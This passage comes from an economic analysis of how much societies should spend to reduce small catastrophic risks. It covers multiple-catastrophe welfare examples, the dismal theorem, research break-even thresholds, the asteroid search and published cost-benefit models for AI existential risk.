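Other catastrophes also affect what a society should pay when survivors are left poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two future catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption unless society prevents it. Consumption now is 1, and without any catastrophe it will be 1 later as well. Welfare is:

W = −(1 / consumption now + 1 / consumption later)

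If society faced only one catastrophe, it would give up as much as 33 per cent of its present and future consumption to prevent it. If a second catastrophe also threatened, society would give up 40 per cent to prevent either one alone, because the other would leave people poorer in the future and make each unit of consumption saved for them worth more. But it would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, rather than 80, because paying to prevent the first leaves it poorer and makes each further sacrifice more painful.

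Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, since 35 is less than 40. The full comparison gives a different answer:

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society does best by preventing exactly one catastrophe. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another example, with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

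Thorstad's background risk is extinction, which lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe because nobody would be left to enjoy what an earlier project saved. Martin and Pindyck's background risk raises that value because their catastrophes only destroy wealth, and the people left poorer would need the savings more.

Martin and Pindyck accept the usual rule for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. The base case easily meets both conditions. Even a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks would have a combined expected cost of $80 trillion, which is about two-thirds of a year's world output, but less than 1 per cent of each year's output if people paid it over 80 years. The problem arises for programmes that would take a large share of everyone's income, so it matters much more for national strategies than for research grants.

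### When the expected loss has no limit

Johnson also tried treating the end of the world as an infinite loss. The expected cost is then infinite at any probability above zero, even one in a trillion. The economist Martin Weitzman ran into a similar problem in 2009 without assuming an infinite loss. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, is that when people know too little about how bad a catastrophe could be, the average loss over all the possibilities may have no upper limit.

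An infinite expected loss depends on "fat tails", meaning that the probability of worse outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a small chance that consumption falls to half its present level. A fall to a quarter is half as likely, a fall to an eighth is half as likely as that, and so on. With the welfare formula in Martin and Pindyck's example, the harm roughly doubles at each step while the probability halves. Every step therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without end. If the probability fell to a quarter of its previous value at each step instead, the total would be finite.

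Weitzman argued that such tails arise from ignorance. People estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited experience, and allowing for mistakes in that estimate raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. He concluded that standard cost-benefit analysis can't reliably assess such risks.

William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special conditions. Besides fat tails, it requires that the harm grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of losing everything, but people don't treat the risk from asteroids that way. Rheinberger and Treich note that much of the debate over the theorem has concerned this assumption about utility.

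Any finite VSL contradicts the assumption too. The woman with $2 million would rather die than live on less than $13,500 of lifetime wealth, so no loss of money can be worse for her than death, and her death has a finite value. In the halving example, a limit of this kind keeps the sum finite, but the expected loss still depends on where the limit lies. It is about twice as large if the harm stops growing after 20 halvings as it is if the harm stops growing after ten.

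Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that maximising expected utility, as usually practised, caps the share of utility that a society may give up to prevent a catastrophe, and that the cap is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If death has a utility of zero, someone facing a one-in-a-million risk of it will give up at most a millionth of her utility. For the woman in the example, that is $10.

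The base case counts only people now alive, so the loss can't exceed 8 billion deaths, and fat tails can't make its expected cost infinite. Counting future generations raises the limit to 10^17 lives on Kent's estimate, or higher if people settle other planets. The expected cost is still finite for any finite number of lives, but it then depends almost entirely on how long one thinks humanity could last.

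## From expected cost to a research budget

In 2015 the British astronomer Martin Rees told the Guardian that it was worth spending $1 billion a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. Boslough (2019) explains the calculation, which assumes that an impact kills a billion people every few million years, values each life at several million dollars, and adds ten years of world output for the recovery. Multiplying that loss by its yearly probability gives about $1 billion a year.

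Rees compared the figure to an insurance premium, but an insurer covers the whole loss. Money spent on asteroids pays for telescopes and studies, which may remove most of the risk or hardly any of it. The same is true of research on the base case, where the expected cost is also $1 billion a year, or $80 billion over a lifetime. If $80 billion of research removed half of the lifetime risk, it would prevent $40 billion of expected harm, for a net loss of $40 billion.

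### The break-even share

Dividing a project's cost by the expected cost of the risk gives the break-even share, the fraction of the risk that the project must remove for its benefit to equal its cost. Suppose that a scholar costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. Then:

$250,000 / $80 billion = 1/320,000

A year's work meets this threshold if it has a 1-in-3,200 chance of producing a result that removes a hundredth of the risk. That reduction must last 80 years, because the $80 billion covers the risk over that period. If the work lowers the risk for only one year, it must remove 1/4,000 of that year's risk. If an American official counts only American deaths, the lifetime risk is valued at $3.3 billion, and the work must remove 1/13,200 of it.

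The threshold is higher if the money has a better use than letting people spend it on themselves. Ordinary disaster prevention is one such use. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review in which the median project returned about $4 per dollar. Science in general may be far better. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000, removing the entire risk is worth only $40 million.

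| Best other use of the money | Break-even share for one scholar-year |
|---|---|
| People spend it on themselves | 1/320,000 |
| Disaster prevention returning $4 per dollar | 1/80,000 |
| Average scientific research | about 1/4,600 |
| Saving lives at $5,000 each | 1/160 |

The third row is probably the most relevant to a research council, though the threshold is lower if the new scholar displaces a worse-than-average project. The last row requires a 63 per cent chance of a result that removes a hundredth of the risk, which few scholars could honestly promise.

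Such a small reduction in a risk is as hard to check as such a small probability. A scholar may well remove 1/320,000 of a risk, but nobody could distinguish the results from those of a scholar who removed nothing. A low threshold makes it easy to believe that a project is worthwhile without providing any evidence that the project achieves anything.

### How returns fall as a field grows

A funder needs to know what one more scholar would add. The average contribution of past scholars can be a poor guide to that, because the first people to study a hazard usually take the easiest and most important questions, leaving harder or less important ones for those who follow.

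Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposes that in fields with many unrelated problems, benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling adds about the same amount. He had earlier reached a similar result for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If a problem is as likely to need between $1 million and $2 million of work as between $10 million and $20 million, then every doubling of the budget has the same chance of solving it. He says the evidence for the logarithmic rule includes data on drug approvals and past research progress.

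Let R be everything spent on a hazard so far, R0 the amount spent at some starting point, and s the share of the original risk that each doubling removes. Then:

share of risk removed = s × log2(R / R0)

The share that one more dollar removes is about 1.44 × s / R. If s is 1 per cent, an extra scholar-year has the following value in the base case:

| Spent so far | Share removed by one more scholar-year | Benefit |
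|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1/310 | $258 million |
| $10 million | 1/2,800 | $28 million |
| $100 million | 1/28,000 | $2.9 million |
| $1 billion | 1/277,000 | $290,000 |
| $10 billion | 1/2.8 million | $29,000 |

Total spending on the field should stop at about $1.15 billion, when another $250,000 buys only $250,000 of benefit. That total is 1.4 per cent of the risk's expected cost. If the money could otherwise go to average science, which returns 70 times what is spent on it, spending on the field should stop at about $16 million.

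The average return hides this. If the field grows from $1 million to $10 billion, it removes about 13 per cent of the risk, for a total benefit of $10.6 billion. That is more than was spent, but the last dollar returned only 12 cents, and nearly $9 billion was spent after the field had passed its best size.

The logarithmic rule is a reasonable guess when little is known about a field, but some problems clearly don't follow it. For example, raising the budget for a vaccine against a new virus from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, since neither sum pays for billions of doses. The 1 per cent in the table is also an assumption, and the right budget is proportional to it.

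### Paying to find out

Research can also be worth its cost because it helps people decide whether to do something expensive. Its value depends on which uncertainties make up the probability. A one-in-a-million estimate may combine a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hazard is real with a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would kill everyone if real. The worry about strangelets was partly like this, because strange matter is either stable or it isn't.

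Suppose that a remedy costs $1 trillion and removes 90 per cent of the risk. Without further study, its benefit is 90 per cent of $80 billion, or $72 billion, so buying it blind loses $928 billion. Now suppose that a study can settle whether the hazard is real. If it is, everyone faces a 1-in-1,000 risk, the expected cost is $80 trillion, and the remedy brings a net gain of $71 trillion. If it is not, society keeps its trillion dollars, as it would have done anyway. Before anyone knows the answer, the study is therefore worth:

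0.001 × ($72 trillion − $1 trillion) = $71 billion

If the one-in-a-million risk were instead a known frequency, like the chance of winning a lottery with a million tickets, the same study could not improve the estimate. The remedy would be a bad purchase with or without the study, so the study would be worth nothing, even though the expected cost of the risk would still be $80 billion.

The study's value also depends on the price of the remedy. If the remedy cost $10 billion, it would be worth buying even without the study. The study would then be worth about $10 billion, mainly because it would very probably show that the purchase was unnecessary. If the remedy cost more than $72 trillion, it would not be worth buying even for a real hazard, so the study would again be worth nothing.

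Decision analysts call the $71 billion the expected value of perfect information. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, points out that real research on global catastrophic risk (GCR) never removes all uncertainty, so the figure is an upper limit on what to pay. Suppose the study detects a real hazard nine times out of ten and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases where there is no hazard. An alarm then raises the probability that the hazard is real from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is enough to justify the remedy, and the study is worth $54 billion. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, an alarm raises the probability only to 0.9 per cent. The remedy's benefit is then about $640 billion, less than its cost, so the study is worth nothing because nobody should act on its result.

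All these values assume $10 million per life. With the income-adjusted value of $1.63 million, the perfect study is worth about $11 billion. Even if the hazard is real, the remedy costs about $140,000 per life saved, so a donor who can save lives for $5,000 each would not want it and would have no use for the study.

Barrett doubts that the VSL suits losses this large. He asks how much a funder could spend on research without paying more per unit of risk reduction. Suppose the best available measure costs $1 billion and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. Research then reveals a measure that costs the same and lowers it by 3 in 10 million. At the old price that reduction would have cost $3 billion, so the research was worth up to $2 billion. The method avoids pricing lives, but it can't show whether the original $1 billion was worth spending.

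### The search for large asteroids

Asteroids are the best test of these ideas, because a search can settle most of the uncertainty about them. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit, they can usually tell whether it is on course to hit the Earth this century.

In 1992 NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* argued that a large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year but would be so destructive that a comprehensive search was the sensible first step. At the discovery rate of the time, a nearly complete census of large asteroids would have taken several centuries. NASA proposed a network of telescopes that would finish in about 25 years. In 1998 the agency committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets more than 1 km across within a decade.

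Early estimates of the risk varied. BBC Science Focus' *Asteroid alert* used odds calculated by the planetary scientists David Morrison and Clark Chapman to get an average of nearly 700 deaths a year. Newberry used a probability of 1 in 5,000 per century for an impact by an object 1 to 10 km across and assumed that it would kill a quarter of humanity, or about 1.9 billion people, which comes to 3,800 deaths a year.

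Astronomers estimated how many asteroids they had not yet found by checking how often their telescopes picked up ones already in the catalogue. If most detections are repeats, few remain to be found. In a 2008 commentary that Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, the astronomer Alan Harris counted 742 large asteroids out of an estimated 940, or 79 per cent. He calculated that the search had dealt with more than 90 per cent of the risk. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) put the share found at nearly 85 per cent and reported that none of those objects would hit the Earth within a century. By 2021, according to Newberry, the share was over 95 per cent.

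| Risk | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an object 1–10 km across, per century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Impact of an object over 10 km across, per century | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Chance that an object 1–10 km across kills a given person within 80 years | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 600,000 |

The last row follows from Newberry's figures. What is left of the risk is close to the base case. The search did not move any asteroids, and the estimated risk fell only because the asteroids it found turned out to be on safe orbits. The search would have saved lives only if it had found one on a collision course and people had then managed to deflect it or prepare for the impact. Newberry therefore multiplies the probability of an impact by the expected deaths and by the chance that a warning would avert them, which he sets at 1 in 20:

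$600 million / (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $31,600 per life saved

That is about 1/300 of the $10 million VSL and about six times what the best charities need to save a life. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder. At 1 in 2, the cost falls to about $3,200, less than GiveWell's estimate for any of its top charities. NASA has since crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which makes 1 in 2 somewhat easier to believe.

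The $31,600 is an average, and the cost per life saved rose steeply as the search went on. Newberry cites an estimate that the programme had cost about $70 million by 2013. If that money dealt with 90 per cent of the risk, it saved lives at about $4,100 each on his assumptions. The next $530 million cut the remaining risk by more than half, but so little risk was left that each life saved cost about $480,000. (Some of that money went towards finding smaller asteroids, which this calculation leaves out.) Newberry estimates that removing the rest of the risk might cost another $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life, but he omits the 1-in-20 chance that a warning helps. Including it raises the cost to $1.5 million per life, which a government using a $10 million VSL should still accept.

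The search for smaller asteroids shows how a better estimate can change a budget decision. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that about 300 casualties a year would remain after the first search, with about half of them standing for property damage from tsunamis. A new search costing $236–397 million would remove 90 per cent of the risk from objects less than 1 km across. Five years later, Harris found that medium-sized asteroids were rarer than astronomers had thought, which cut the estimate to about 80 casualties a year. If the new catalogue stays useful for 50 years and every warning works, the cost per casualty avoided rises from $17,000–29,000 to $66,000–110,000. Harris compared the remaining risk to that of dying in a fireworks accident and asked how much further anyone needed to reduce it.

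### Matheny's estimate and current spending

Asteroids more than 10 km across raise a different question, because they might kill everyone. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what it would cost to guard against them. He put the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at about one in a million, and assumed that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would halve it. He also assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion:

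0.000001 × 0.5 × 10 billion × 1.6 million years = 8 billion life-years

$20 billion / 8 billion = $2.50 per life-year

At that price, the system would be far better value than any health programme, but nearly all of the benefit goes to people not yet born. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the system saves 4,000 lives on average, at $5 million each. That is half the American VSL and about a thousand times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. If future people also count but the extinction risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only another 500 years, and the cost is $8,000 per life-year.

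AI Impacts suggests combining Matheny's 50 per cent with a later cost estimate of $250 million a year for a search and a deflection test. If the annual risk of killing everyone is 1 in 100 million, the cost is about $6 million per life, close to the figure for Matheny's system.

In 2010 the United States spent only about $4 million a year on searching for asteroids and less than $1 million on ways to prevent an impact, according to the National Research Council. For 2026, NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304 million for planetary defence, including $266 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids. Congress raised the telescope's share to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million to keep the telescope's launch on schedule (AGU,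 2026). NASA's request shows planetary defence spending falling to about $80 million a year from 2028, when most of the work on the telescope should be finished.

Whether the higher spending is justified depends on how much risk remains from undiscovered asteroids. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites a 2010 estimate that this risk still amounted to an average of 91 deaths a year, or $910 million a year at $10 million per life. A telescope that costs $300 million a year for a few years and removes half of that risk for several decades easily passes a government's cost-benefit test, if people act on its warnings.

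The case for urgent research on deflection is weaker. In *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (2015), Harris (a different Alan Harris), Boslough and colleagues thought it hard to justify spending taxpayers' money on how to deflect objects over 300 metres across. The chance of such an impact is about 1 in 70,000 a year, or nearly 1 in 900 over a lifetime, so the probability alone doesn't settle whether the research is worth funding. They also thought people would probably practise on smaller asteroids before having to face a large one. This is a better reason to wait, since research needn't be paid for now if delaying it adds no risk.

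### Why too few scholars may do this work

No company can charge 8 billion people for slightly reducing their risk of dying in a catastrophe, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. People and governments therefore have a reason to let others pay. If each doubling of spending removes 1 per cent of the risk, the world should spend about $1.15 billion in the base case. The United States, counting only its own citizens, would spend about $48 million, and smaller countries would spend less.

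Universities reward scholars partly with reputation, which goes to the few who publish something new first. Research on catastrophes can benefit everyone without earning a scholar that reputation. A scholar who shows that a feared hazard isn't real may save the world the expense of a remedy, but a finding that nothing will happen is hard to make exciting. A scholar whose warning prevents a catastrophe can't point to the catastrophe as evidence that the warning was right.

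Some of this research gets done anyway because it is interesting for other reasons. Astronomers have learned about the history of the solar system from asteroid surveys, and Harris noted that the planners of one large telescope had made the asteroid search only one of its many scientific goals. Research on how a hypothetical technology might fail has fewer side benefits.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a count of about 10 studies of global catastrophic or existential risk published in 2010 and about 150 in 2023. The early studies were mostly about natural hazards. The focus moved to climate change around 2010, and has since moved to AI. If each study took one scholar-year at $250,000, the 2023 studies cost about $38 million in total, an eighth of NASA's request for planetary defence. The count probably misses much relevant work on pandemics, nuclear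 weapons and computer security by people who don't use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

The right size for a field depends on what another scholar would achieve, so a small field is not necessarily too small. That contribution may shrink as the field grows. If annual output rose steadily from 10 studies in 2010 to 150 in 2023, and returns are logarithmic, an added study was worth about a fifteenth as much in 2023 as in 2010.

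### When more research does not help

Officials often respond slowly to research, or not at all. NASA took six years to commit to the search its own workshop had proposed in 1992. According to the 2003 study, the search for asteroids was generally limited by money, not technology, yet as of 2026 the space telescope meant to do much of that work has still not launched. Governments would have to trust scientists enough to spend about 1 per cent of a year's world output on the imagined $1 trillion remedy. If there is only a 1-in-10 chance that they would, the value of the study falls from $71 billion to $7.1 billion. That is still a great deal, but the same discount applies to ordinary projects whose benefits exceed their costs by much less.

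Research can also create danger. A scholar-year that just breaks even at 1/320,000 lowers each person's lifetime risk by about 3 in a trillion. If something the scholar publishes raises the risk from another cause by the same amount, the benefit disappears. Newberry avoids discussing asteroid deflection in detail partly because some of the information could be dangerous.

Clancy has modelled this trade-off for science as a whole, weighing the higher incomes and better health that come from faster science against the risk that it also speeds up discoveries that let people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, if there is no risk of ending civilisation, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill less than an extra 0.15 per cent of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. The specialists and superforecasters in the existential risk tournament expected far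 fewer deaths than that.

The risk of extinction makes it much less clear whether to speed up science. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, science should not be sped up at all if the specialists are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher if the superforecasters are right. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He also considers whether faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner.

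His result can't be transferred directly to catastrophe research. Science in general brings large benefits that can outweigh some added danger, whereas a study meant only to reduce a one-in-a-million risk has a much smaller benefit to outweigh the harm from a mistake. But most such studies create no new means of killing people. The concern is serious for laboratory work on pathogens and much smaller for asteroid surveys, so it is more a reason to choose carefully what to study and publish than a reason to avoid the subject.

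The same scholars could also work on many other hazards. It is easy to think of hazards that seem to have a probability of about one in a million. But if the total chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone within a lifetime is at most 1 per cent, no more than about 10,000 separate hazards can be that likely. If the list had 100,000 hazards, their average probability could be at most 1 in 10 million, which would cut the average expected cost to $8 billion.

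Larger risks should usually come first. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives the example of one extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and others of 1 in 10 billion or less, where cutting the largest by a tenth does more good than halving all the rest. When hazards are equally large, the $80 billion is the same for each, so the money should go wherever another scholar would remove the largest share of the risk. That may favour work that applies to several hazards. In Barrett's model, stockpiling food reduces the harm from both asteroid impacts and nuclear war, so a scholar who found a cheaper way to do it would lower both risks.

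## Published calculations for AI risk

Most people who publish an estimate of AI risk put it thousands of times higher than one in a million. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on the subject since 2016, and published its fourth round in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts asked respondents for the chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

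These answers don't give the chance that AI kills a particular person, because they also cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the main question sets no deadline. The sample is also weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The survey probably underrepresents people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less of their work.

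The wording of questions affects the answers here too. The same survey gives an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation will be automated only by 2098. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who complained that many questions in the previous round were written from the perspective of people who already expect a catastrophe.

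Some well-known researchers give similar figures for a much shorter period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that 10 per cent was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

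Forecasters give lower numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a figure of about 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century, which was the specialists' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 per cent.

IDM's headline comes from a different study, in which an MIT panel of 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's definition of a catastrophe included any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a loss of that size might not kill anyone. A 10 per cent chance of exactly a million deaths gives the average person a 1-in-80,000 risk, about 12 times the base case.

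Sceptics more often reject attempts to estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, than offer their own estimates. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says that the odds of an asteroid impact that might end civilisation, about 1 in 700,000 a year, lie within the range that individual experts have given for extinction from AI. Over an 80-year life, those odds come to about 1 in 9,000, still more than 100 times the base case.

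| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Multiple of base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No deadline | 10% | 100,000 |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% | Above 100,000 |
| Tournament specialists, median | Extinction | This century | 3% | 30,000 |
| Superforecasters, median | Extinction | This century | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Base case | Death from one cause | A lifetime | 0.0001% | 1 |

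The two best-known calculations of what to spend on AI risk start from probabilities near the top of this range.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider AI together with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They ask whether the US government should pay to make such a catastrophe less likely over the next ten years, counting only American lives.

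The probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord got the AI figure by multiplying two estimates, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Together the three risks come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. On these figures, the average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

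Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points:

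0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious values for several of these inputs. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7 per cent is the highest discount rate that US agencies had to use. The calculation also assumes that the government pays everything at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. With the department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

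The result depends mainly on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Ord's probabilities make that reduction easier to believe, but they are not used in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend the reduction by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". But the thought experiment only restates the probability and gives no evidence that the measures would work that often.

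With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At 1 in 2,000, its costs exceed its benefits. Someone who accepts a risk of 1.85 per cent a decade has to believe that $400 billion can remove about a twentieth of it, which is not an extreme claim, but someone who puts the decade's risk at 0.1 per cent has to believe that the package removes all of it.

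Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. They also argue separately for the pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. This argument relies on how often bad pandemics have happened and is the most convincing part of their case, but it doesn't support spending on AI.

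On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is roughly 1/700 of the decade's AI risk under Ord's estimate. If the lifetime risk is only one in a million, the spending cannot pay for itself, because removing all of that risk would save an expected 330 American lives, worth $2.3 billion at $7 million each.

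### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI. He notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

His model has one person who stands for everybody. She divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk, and at the end of the period AI either kills her or leaves her to enjoy the rest of her life. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

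**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the $10 million VSL divided by annual consumption of $56,000, which makes it worth about 180 years of consumption. Using what he considers low values for the other two factors, Jones gets:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

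The same multiplication in dollars gives $1,000 per American (0.01 × 1% × $10 million). Parson's rule for the best budget has the same form.

To get more exact results, Jones has to specify how spending affects risk. He assumes that the risk is 1 per cent without any spending and that money can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent, and that each further year's GDP would remove half of what is left of it. If the danger is ten years away, he calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

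The best share varies a good deal with the inputs but stays large. It is 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk is removable and 8.3 per cent if the VSL is $5 million. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations. Each drew random values for the risk (0 to 2 per cent), the removable share (0 to 100 per cent) and the VSL ($5 million to $15 million), with every value in each range equally likely. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. Raising the maximum risk to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent of GDP and cut the proportion of runs with a best share of zero to 13 per cent.

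These figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the draft's main conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. However, it gives the period of risk as "the next decade or two" instead of one decade. In January 2026 Stanford Graduate School of Business still gave an average of slightly more than 8 per cent.

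The percentages are hard to reconcile with a VSL of $10 million. At that value, lowering someone's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent is worth $25,000, but in the baseline that reduction costs a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person. The full programme, at 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

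The mismatch seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of payments when he calculates how far the risk falls, but appears to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the person gives up consumption in all ten years, the cost is ten times as high, and with the baseline inputs it is best to spend nothing. This does not affect his simpler point that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, so a programme that removed the whole risk would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades.

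### The model at one in a million

Jones also works out when it is best to spend nothing. That happens if:

**years of spending × share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × willingness to pay < 1**

Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In ten years' time, after discounting, the rest of the person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1 per cent risk is removable, so she would pay 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate that half. The test value is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3, which is roughly the return on the first dollar by Jones's accounting. Some spending is worthwhile because the value is above 1.

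For a one-in-a-million risk, willingness to pay falls to 0.00006 years of GDP and the test value to 0.0003, which means the first dollar spent returns 0.03 cents. The best budget is therefore zero, even though the calculation puts the entire lifetime risk within the next ten years.

| Risk within ten years | Jones's test value | Best annual spending in Jones's model | Test value if all ten years' costs count |
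|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 23.2% of GDP | 0.6 |
| 1% | 3 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.3% of GDP | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | Nothing | 0.03 |
| One in a million | 0.0003 | Nothing | 0.00003 |

When all ten years' costs are included, a 10 per cent risk has a test value of 3, and the best share is again 15.8 per cent. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey would therefore give Jones's baseline result if all of that 10 per cent were a risk of death within a decade. The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent, spread over the rest of the century, is about 0.05 per cent a decade, which is too low to justify any spending under either version of the test.

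The simulations rarely sample risks as small as the base case. When every value between 0 and 2 per cent is equally likely, only about 1 run in 20,000 has a risk below one in a million.

The zero comes more from the assumed shape of the curve than from the small probability. Jones calibrates the curve by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve, then extends it smoothly back to the first dollar. With American GDP at $31 trillion, this means the first year of a scholar's work on the subject, at $250,000, would remove only about 1 part in 360 million of the risk. To break even, counting only American lives, that scholar would need to remove 1 part in 13,200.

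A guess about what trillions of dollars would achieve is poor evidence of what the first million would achieve. The early search for asteroids dealt with most of the risk from large ones for about $70 million, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the cost of a planetary shield. There may be no comparably cheap first steps for reducing AI risk. If there are, they would change the budget for a tiny risk but barely affect the budget for a large one.

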